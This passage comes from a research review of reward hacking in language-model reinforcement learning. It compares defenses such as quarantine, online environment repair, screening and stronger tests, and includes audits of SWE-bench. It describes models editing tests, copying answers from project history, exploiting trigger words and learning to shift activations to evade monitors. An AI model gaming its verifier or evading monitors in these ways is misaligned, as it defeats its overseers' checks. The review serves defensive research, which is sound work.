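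Quarantine failed because one flag among 16 rollouts was enough to remove a task. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of valid solutions, a task on which all 16 rollouts are correct has a 28% chance of removal each time it comes up. Real hacks also lead to removals, particularly on hard tasks, where hacking emerged 2.4 times faster than on easy ones. By step 55, quarantine had removed 251 of the 256 tasks. Hacking rose sharply two steps later and made up 69% of rollouts at the end of training. Hacks on the last five tasks must have gone undetected or no longer led to removal.

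### How reliable the comparison is

Repair beat screening by eight tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (37.5–55.0% for repair and 30.8–49.2% for screening). A paired test, which compares the methods task by task, is more sensitive and gives p = 0.043 for repair against screening and p = 0.015 for repair against the penalty. The result against screening would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for even these two comparisons.

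These calculations also include only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Every run used the same random seed, so they do not measure how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. That variation can be large. Among Wong and colleagues' screened runs that differed only in the seed, some ended up hacking and others did not.

The other variants also provide some support. Grouping environments without the designer's labels gave a Pass@8 of 45.8%, as did repair without reference solutions. Of the six repair runs that started from the fine-tuned model and used all eight groups of repositories, five scored between 44.2% and 46.7%, and the sixth scored only 39.2%. The penalty, screening, the budgeted audits and a judge that read only the code scored between 38.3% and 40.0%. Despite the one low repair run, such a consistent gap is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

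The gap largely disappears on an easier set of 64 tasks with two kinds of loophole that did not appear in training. The model trained with repair solved these tasks in 54.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for screening and 51.4% for the penalty. None of the three models hacked these tasks, while the undefended model hacked in 26.2% of attempts.

The setting is also narrow. The model was small, had already learned from examples of hacks, and submitted its code in a single turn. Agents that work over many turns can leave changes in databases or outside services, which these detectors would miss. The researchers also built the environments they used to test their method, and nobody appears to have replicated the results yet.

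Developers of larger systems also repair environments after seeing how agents exploit them. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents with a mixture of tasks, says that models copied existing solutions during early experiments. Its developers removed the project history, build files and duplicate code that had exposed the answers, and restored protected tests before scoring. They do not report how much this helped. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which describes hardening environments for a 120-billion-parameter model, lists several kinds of hack, including leaked references and lookup tables.

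### Early repairs and the spread of fixes

Lu and colleagues also ran their repair system before training, using exploits that the starting model could already find. The table gives Pass@8 for each combination of timing and spreading.

| | Each task separately | With spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| During training | 44.2% | 46.7% |

Without spreading, the repairs before training fixed only nine tasks, and hacking took over as if there were no defense. When the patches were spread, six of them and their copies secured 192 tasks, which kept hacks at 0.05% of rollouts. Repairing during training adds only five points, or six tasks, to that result, and the intervals overlap. A stronger search before training, such as the one by Zeng and colleagues, who used a dedicated attacker that could read the verifier's code, might narrow the difference further.

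The partial repairs had a surprisingly large effect. After the 192 repairs, the other 64 tasks still had loopholes, but only 14 hacks occurred on them in the whole run. When the system repaired tasks individually during training, it patched only 81 of the 256, and hacking still nearly disappeared.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible explanation. All tasks train the same model, so a task that rejects an exploit makes the policy less likely to use it on other tasks too, while a task that accepts it does the opposite. In simplified form, an exploit gains on the correct answer if

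share of tasks that accept it > overall pass rate,

where each task counts in proportion to how often the policy tries the exploit there and how strongly training on that task affects the others. As the policy improves, its pass rate rises and the exploit has to work on more tasks to keep growing. Some exploits can therefore spread early in training and decline later.

In one experiment, researchers trained a tiny model to multiply single digits. The verifier also accepted one wrong answer for each of 64 problems, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses. After training, that share fell to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer, but rose to 16.0% when all the problems had the same one. Sharing a wrong answer across problems made no difference when each problem had its own copy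 of the model.

The choice of repair also mattered. One patch removed a wrong answer that worked everywhere, and another removed the same number of separate errors. The first patch left the model more accurate than the second did, by 8 percentage points at the usual learning rate and 38 at a higher one. The researchers have not tested the explanation on a full language model, but it suggests repairing the most widely shared loopholes first.

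Experience with larger models fits this advice. In a run by the data company Snowflake, the environments still contained the full project history, so nearly all tasks may have had the same loophole. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* reports that the share of rollouts searching that history rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

Repairs don't have to take effect immediately. With a delay of 20 steps, hacks made up 0.21% of rollouts and Pass@8 was 45.0%. In these runs, 20 steps took roughly two to three hours, which could give a person time to review each patch. With a delay of 50 steps, hacks made up 0.38% of rollouts, but Pass@8 fell to 39.2%, slightly below the result for screening. The delay may have caused this drop, or runs may vary that much anyway. Both delays were shorter than the 72 steps that hacking took to become common without a defense, so the experiment does not show what happens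 when repairs arrive later than that.

Spreading repairs took 11 original patches and 0.49 GPU-hours, versus 82 patches and 0.86 GPU-hours for separate repairs. Both used little compute compared with a complete training run, which took at least 108 GPU-hours.

### Repairing weak tests

Locking files and isolating the verifier cannot fix tests that check too little. Lu and colleagues built 32 more tasks that had these protections from the start but only two or three test cases each. One task asked for the largest value of a formula involving two numbers. Both test examples had the answer 1, so the policy learned to return 1 for every number of a certain form, although the correct answer for 15 is 5.

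When an incorrect program passes the tests without touching a protected file and behaves the same in a clean environment, the usual four detectors miss it. Differential fuzzing generates five new inputs from the task description and compares the answers of the programs that passed. If the answers differ, at least one program is wrong, and the system adds tests based on the reference solution. If every program makes the same mistake, the system has to detect that their shared answer violates the task description.

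| Defense over 60 training steps | Patches | Hacks during training | Pass@8 on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation only | 0 | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| Online repair without differential fuzzing | 1 | 22.2% | 35.0% |
| Online repair with differential fuzzing | 88 | 2.1% | 35.0% |

The new tests reduced hacking tenfold but did not improve Pass@8 compared with repair that added only one patch. The model seems to have learned about as much from tests that rewarded some wrong programs as from better ones.

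Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found something similar in a preregistered experiment, one whose main analysis is fixed in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred stronger ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but after 400 steps, across five seeds, the models trained on the stronger tests were only 0.2 points better on new tasks. The data ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points at the 95% confidence level. The share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow during training.

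The theory by Li, Pandey and Chen may explain both results. A program that returns 1 for certain numbers works on only one task, so training on other tasks does little to encourage it. An exploit that edits the tests works on many tasks and can spread. Lu and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. With weak tests, the hack rate averaged 22.3% over the whole run and 24.2% in the last ten steps, compared with 36.9% and 66.1% in the main experiment without a defense.

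Stronger tests can still improve learning on longer tasks. For each of 17,861 software repair tasks, Snowflake had an agent try to write a wrong fix that passed the tests, and it succeeded on 5,351. The agent then strengthened the tests, and Snowflake trained a model on 4,889 of the tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. Training with the stronger tests gave better results on new tasks at every checkpoint, and the model was better after 200 steps than the one trained with the original tests was after 350.

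Stronger tests helped more in Snowflake's experiment than in Zhang's, possibly because Snowflake selected only tasks with known weaknesses or because its agents worked over many turns. Snowflake and Zhang both strengthened their tests before training, so their results show the benefit of stronger tests but not whether adding them during a run helps.

### Repair after hacking has taken over

Lu and colleagues tested online repair on a model that had already learned to hack despite a penalty on its reasoning, training it for another 80 steps. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps. But a rollout counts as a hack only if it passes, so the drop mainly shows that the patches worked. The policy may have kept trying exploits that no longer passed.

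The model still hacked in 85.7% of attempts at new tasks whose loopholes were open, almost as often as the model that had completed its training with the penalty (86.9%). Its Pass@8 was only 25.8%. Models trained with online repair from the start almost never hacked the same tasks.

One likely reason is that repair discourages an exploit only in groups that contain a correct solution. A policy that hacks almost every time produces few correct solutions, so many groups provide no signal once the exploit stops working. The model may also have learned to distinguish repaired environments from unrepaired ones, though the experiment did not test this. If a designer discovers hacking late, returning to a checkpoint saved before it began and training in the repaired environments may work better than continuing with the corrupted model, though none of the 20 runs tried this.

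## Measuring the cost in task performance and choosing among the measures

A defense can stop an exploit and still leave the designer with a poor model, because the model may learn less than it would have in an environment without the loophole. To measure that loss, the designer has to know what the same training would have achieved in that environment.

### Comparing four models

Wong and colleagues compare four models:

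- the model before training (B)
- a model trained with the loophole closed (C)
- a model trained with the loophole open and no defense (U)
- a model trained with the loophole open and the defense in place (D)

They test all four with the loophole closed, so only real solutions count, and repeat each kind of training with ten seeds. If C, D and U are the true pass rates, C − D is the performance the defense failed to preserve, and (D − U)/(C − U) is the share of the damage it prevented.

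Their biography environment shows why all four are necessary. Training with the redesigned judge nearly tripled the share of true facts compared with training without a defense. But the model trained with that judge improved by only 9 points over its starting level, while the model trained without the loophole improved by 26.

The shortfall C − D combines the harm from remaining hacks with the harm from the defense itself. Training a fifth model with the loophole closed and the defense still running can separate the two. Wu and Tang did this for their activation-based correction and found that the correction alone barely reduced performance. With the loophole open, the corrected model fell about 3 points short, so most of that shortfall probably came from hacks that the correction did not prevent.

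Lu and colleagues compared defenses across 20 runs, but they did not train a model with every loophole closed from the start. Their results can therefore be used to rank the defenses, but not to measure how far the best one falls short of training in an environment without loopholes. They set a target for the true pass rate in advance, but it only required the defended model to score no more than two points below the undefended one. They also tested with the loopholes open, which shows whether a model still hacks when it can. A designer needs this test too, since a model may solve problems honestly only when the loopholes are closed.

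Improvement over the untrained model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards had a small or negative effect in other model families, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one family and including a run with random rewards.

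### Rising scores and lucky runs

The reward recorded during training cannot replace this comparison. In Zhang's experiment, weak tests inflated the training reward without noticeably harming the model. In other cases, a high reward can hide a failure to learn. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models to add decimal numbers, using deliberately flawed verifiers. When the verifier accepted close answers as well as correct ones, nearly every rollout earned reward by about step 50, and the model stopped improving well short of what it could have learned.

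A single run can mislead because chance affects whether the policy finds an exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training against a judge model collapsed in five of ten seeds, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. At that rate, a designer who ran three seeds would see no collapse one time in eight. Even after ten runs without hacking, the chance that the policy will hack in the next run could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

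*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of verifier errors, all with the same seed. When the verifier accepted 15% of wrong programs instead of 5%, the best test reward rose from 0.892 to 0.906. Extra errors are unlikely to have helped, so differences of this size are probably chance. These figures are each run's peak, so they would not show a later collapse. Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report the best and final checkpoints, and to show the true reward alongside the training reward.

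### Valid work that loses its reward

A lower true pass rate shows that a defense hurts task performance, but not why. The defense may deny reward to valid work, remove the learning signal from hard tasks, hide useful information, or use up computation and labor. The designer can measure each of these effects separately.

The first depends on how common hacks are. Suppose a monitor has a false positive rate of 5% and catches 90% of hacks:

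| Valid rollouts | Hacks | Valid rollouts flagged | Hacks flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 | 15 | 18 | 45% |
| 300 | 2 | 15 | 1.8 | 89% |

The monitor is equally accurate in both rows and flags 15 valid rollouts in each, but in the second row it catches only about two hacks. As a defense succeeds, hacks become rarer and training moves from the first row toward the second, so the monitor flags more valid rollouts for each hack it catches. Turning the monitor off could let the hacks return, so it is often better to keep it and make each flag less harmful, for example by using the flag to start a repair instead of a penalty.

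An average error rate also does not show which correct work goes unrewarded. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but 0.6% on the easiest. The same verifier caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The designer should therefore measure errors on the policy's own rollouts, at the start and end of training, and separately for easy and hard tasks.

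Quarantine multiplies false positives because a single flag removes the whole task. If a sound task produces eight valid rollouts and each has a 5% chance of a false flag, the chance of losing the task is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

per visit. After three visits it is 71%, and after ten it is 98%. A task with only one valid rollout has a 5% chance per visit, so false alarms tend to remove the tasks that the policy solves best. Requiring two flags before removal would lower the 34% to about 6%.

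These figures assume that the monitor's errors are independent. If a monitor tends to misjudge every solution to the same task, as rule-based verifiers often do, it will remove fewer sound tasks, but it will remove those almost every time. The two-flag rule will then help less.

### Lost signal, hidden information and extra work

Some groups give GRPO no learning signal even with a perfect verifier. If the policy solves a task 6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no solution, and at a solve rate of 1% the chance is 85%. The harm from a defense is the number of additional groups that lose their signal, compared with a run in which the loophole is closed. The 18.2% of groups that gave no signal under screening in Lu and colleagues' experiment is hard to interpret without that comparison.

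Progress on hard tasks is a more direct measure. Lu and colleagues grouped their training tasks by how often the starting model solved them. With online repair, the pass rate rose more than eightfold on hard tasks, which the starting model solved at most 6% of the time. On medium tasks, which it solved 6% to 35% of the time, the pass rate rose to more than 53%. An overall average could hide the fact that a defense helps only on easy tasks.

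Masking and blinding can hide information that an agent needs to do a task honestly. In ImpossibleBench, for example, agents did worse on ordinary tasks without access to the tests. A designer can estimate the loss in performance before training by running the starting model with and without the hidden feature. If the feature contains answers, the drop in score will include points the model had earned by exploiting them. When the feature is web access, the designer can avoid this problem by using tasks with no published solutions. Cutting off the web then removes documentation but no answers, so any drop comes from losing legitimate help. For blinding, the loss depends on how much the forbidden variable reveals about the right answer, so the designer can compare error rates with and without that variable.

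The extra computation these measures require ranges from negligible to substantial. Gupta and Joshi report that using a small model to recheck only rejected answers added 6% to the time per training step, while a system that combined rules with a model verifier added 25.7% to training time. Both improved accuracy by between 2 and 3 points. Lu and colleagues tested audits of about 30% of all rollouts, which took 12,160 calls in the training run to a ground-truth verifier that most designers don't have.

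Measuring the loss in task performance takes a lot of compute. Training each of the three models with ten seeds requires 30 runs, or 3,240 GPU-hours if each run takes the 108 GPU-hours that Lu and colleagues needed for a small model. Each further defense adds only ten runs because it can share the same baselines. For a large model, the designer will usually have to run the comparison on a smaller one, even though the larger model may find different exploits.

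### Wrongly refused and wrongly granted reward

Verifiers and defenses can both withhold reward from correct work or give it to incorrect work, and research on verifier errors helps show which mistake does more damage. In that research, a false positive is a wrongly granted reward, because a verifier tests for correctness. For a monitor, which tests for hacks, a false positive is a valid rollout flagged as a hack.

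Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze errors that are random, apart from depending on whether the answer is correct. If a verifier refuses a share f of correct answers and grants reward to a share g of wrong ones, a correct answer earns 1 − f on average and a wrong one earns g. The difference is

J = 1 − f − g.

Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the analysis, the share p of wrong answers then changes at the rate

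dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, wrong answers die out eventually and errors only slow this down. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. A verifier that refuses 30% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones has J = 0.3, so it still teaches the policy to be correct.

In experiments on Python problems, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as the theory predicts, but wrongly granted rewards did slightly more harm than wrongly refused ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, models trained at J = 0.3 solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were wrongly refused rewards and 14.6% when most were wrongly granted, compared with 20.8% without errors. All the runs with errors had the same limited training time, so slower learning also meant a lower final score.

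The difference is much larger when the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn. Egashira and colleagues had a verifier reject correct answers in a common format. The model learned to avoid the format and eventually performed about as well as with a sound verifier. They also had the verifier accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it before mostly correct reasoning and stopped improving at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output, and its true pass rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound verifier.

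The damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start and how large an advantage the word gave. When a word earned reward only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of the damage, because an error that is rare at first can still cause a collapse.

Verifier errors do little harm if the policy cannot learn to exploit them. In Zhang's runs, wrong programs made up about the same share of rewarded answers throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from the wider literature that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the policy can find the error and reproduce it.

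This favors strict verifiers but does not justify unlimited strictness. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that its results do not establish a general preference for one kind of error, partly because swapping the two error rates also changes the verifier's overall accuracy. The broader evidence is also limited, since of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model and most use mathematics problems.

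Designers can also recover some wrongly refused rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker and has a small language model recheck rejected answers. The training algorithm uses the results to estimate how often the checker is wrong and correct its updates. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 1.2 to 2.8 points. However, the method assumes that the checker's errors are random, and nobody has tested it with an exploit that the policy can learn.

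### Tests that reject correct repairs

For programming problems, a failed test usually seems more reliable than a passed one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs, but that some programs that passed were still wrong. It argues against treating passes and failures as equally reliable in training. In tasks built from real software projects, though, failures can be as misleading as passes.

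OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the implementation that the description did not mention. One imported a function by a name that only the original programmer had chosen, so other correct repairs failed.
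- In 26 tasks, the tests checked additional behavior. One original repair had fixed three bugs, but the task described only one of them.
- The other seven had various problems.

The rate applies to tasks that a model often failed, so it is probably lower across the whole benchmark. But three experts had already reviewed each task when OpenAI created the benchmark, so at least 82 flawed tasks passed careful review.

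OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigating agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. Other tests accepted incomplete repairs, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents considered the main problem in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

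An independent audit described in the LessWrong forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That roughly agrees with OpenAI's count, which also includes tasks with weak tests. Yet the best models passed 80.3% of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or remembered answers.

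These are benchmarks, but developers build training environments from software repairs in much the same way. In training, an unfair test can slow learning and also reinforce exploits. Suppose seven of eight rollouts repair the bug correctly but fail because they chose a different function name, and the eighth edits the tests and passes. The hack receives an advantage of +2.65 and each correct repair −0.38. A test that rejects correct work makes the task effectively impossible, so only a hack, a guess or a remembered answer can earn reward. The finding that wrongly withholding reward is fairly harmless therefore holds only if the policy has no exploit available.

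Unfair tests also distort the true pass rate if the designer uses them to measure it. Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs that the stricter tests rejected and found that only 47.6% were clearly wrong. The designer should check a sample of the failures by hand before blaming a defense for a drop in the true pass rate. Such checks take a lot of work. OpenAI's audits required at least 828 individual reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro.

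### Choosing a measure

If a designer can close the loophole without hiding anything useful, doing so usually has the fewest drawbacks, because it needs no monitor and doesn't withhold reward from valid work. To close a known leak, the research institute Epoch AI deletes the project history from after the original bug report, blocks the network and installs the required packages in advance, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The alternative is to give up the tasks, as the ranking site Artificial Analysis did with SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the site dropped the benchmark after finding that some models had copied solutions from the project history.

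If a model can edit its verifier, designers should isolate the verifier and run it on stored honest solutions to check that it still accepts them. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, repairing such environments preserved more performance than penalizing or screening hacks, although each result came from one run.

When test suites are weak, the designer can choose which to repair first. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones. The counts predicted on which tasks training would later reward them, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewards for such solutions. The new tests must also accept correct solutions written by someone who has not seen the reference repair, or they may repeat the flaws that OpenAI found.

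A subjective judge is harder to repair because the rubric may be wrong. In a study of medical answers that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with a weak judge raised the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet from 39% to 65%. The share did not rise this way with a strong judge, but judges who did not see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Adding judges may help little. Another study found that nine leading models made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. People should therefore compare a sample of answers from before and after training without using the rubric.

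If a loophole has to stay open, the designer can add easier tasks and withhold reward from detected hacks, though Wong and colleagues found no intervention that fully stopped hacking without reducing performance. A penalty suits hacks that a program can prove, such as a changed test file. When a probe detects the hacks, screening is safer than a penalty because it does not teach the policy to shift its activations.

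Occasional use of a trusted verifier is not enough to remove the habit. When Egashira and colleagues used one every ten steps, training still collapsed. Using it every other step prevented the collapse, but the model kept producing the trigger word.

| Situation | What to try first | Cost to watch | When to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known leak | Remove the answer but keep earlier history and necessary packages | Hidden information | If honest attempts fail for lack of a tool or document, supply a local copy. If agents still find answers, search for another route. |
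| Editable verifier | Run protected tests in a fresh container | Valid work refused reward | If stored honest solutions fail, copy over the files they need. If attacks still work, redesign the grading system. |
| Weak tests | Strengthen the tests that accept the most wrong samples | Valid work refused reward, labor | If independent correct solutions fail, relax the new tests. If one wrong answer spreads across tasks, pause training and repair them together. |
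| Subjective judge | Use a stronger judge and have people compare samples without the rubric | Labor | If the judge's scores rise but people's ratings do not, stop and rewrite the rubric. |
| Loophole that cannot be closed | Add easier tasks, penalize proven hacks and screen suspected ones | Lost signal on hard tasks | If flags disappear but audits still find hacks, return to an earlier checkpoint and change the monitor. If hacking returns, leave the tasks out. |
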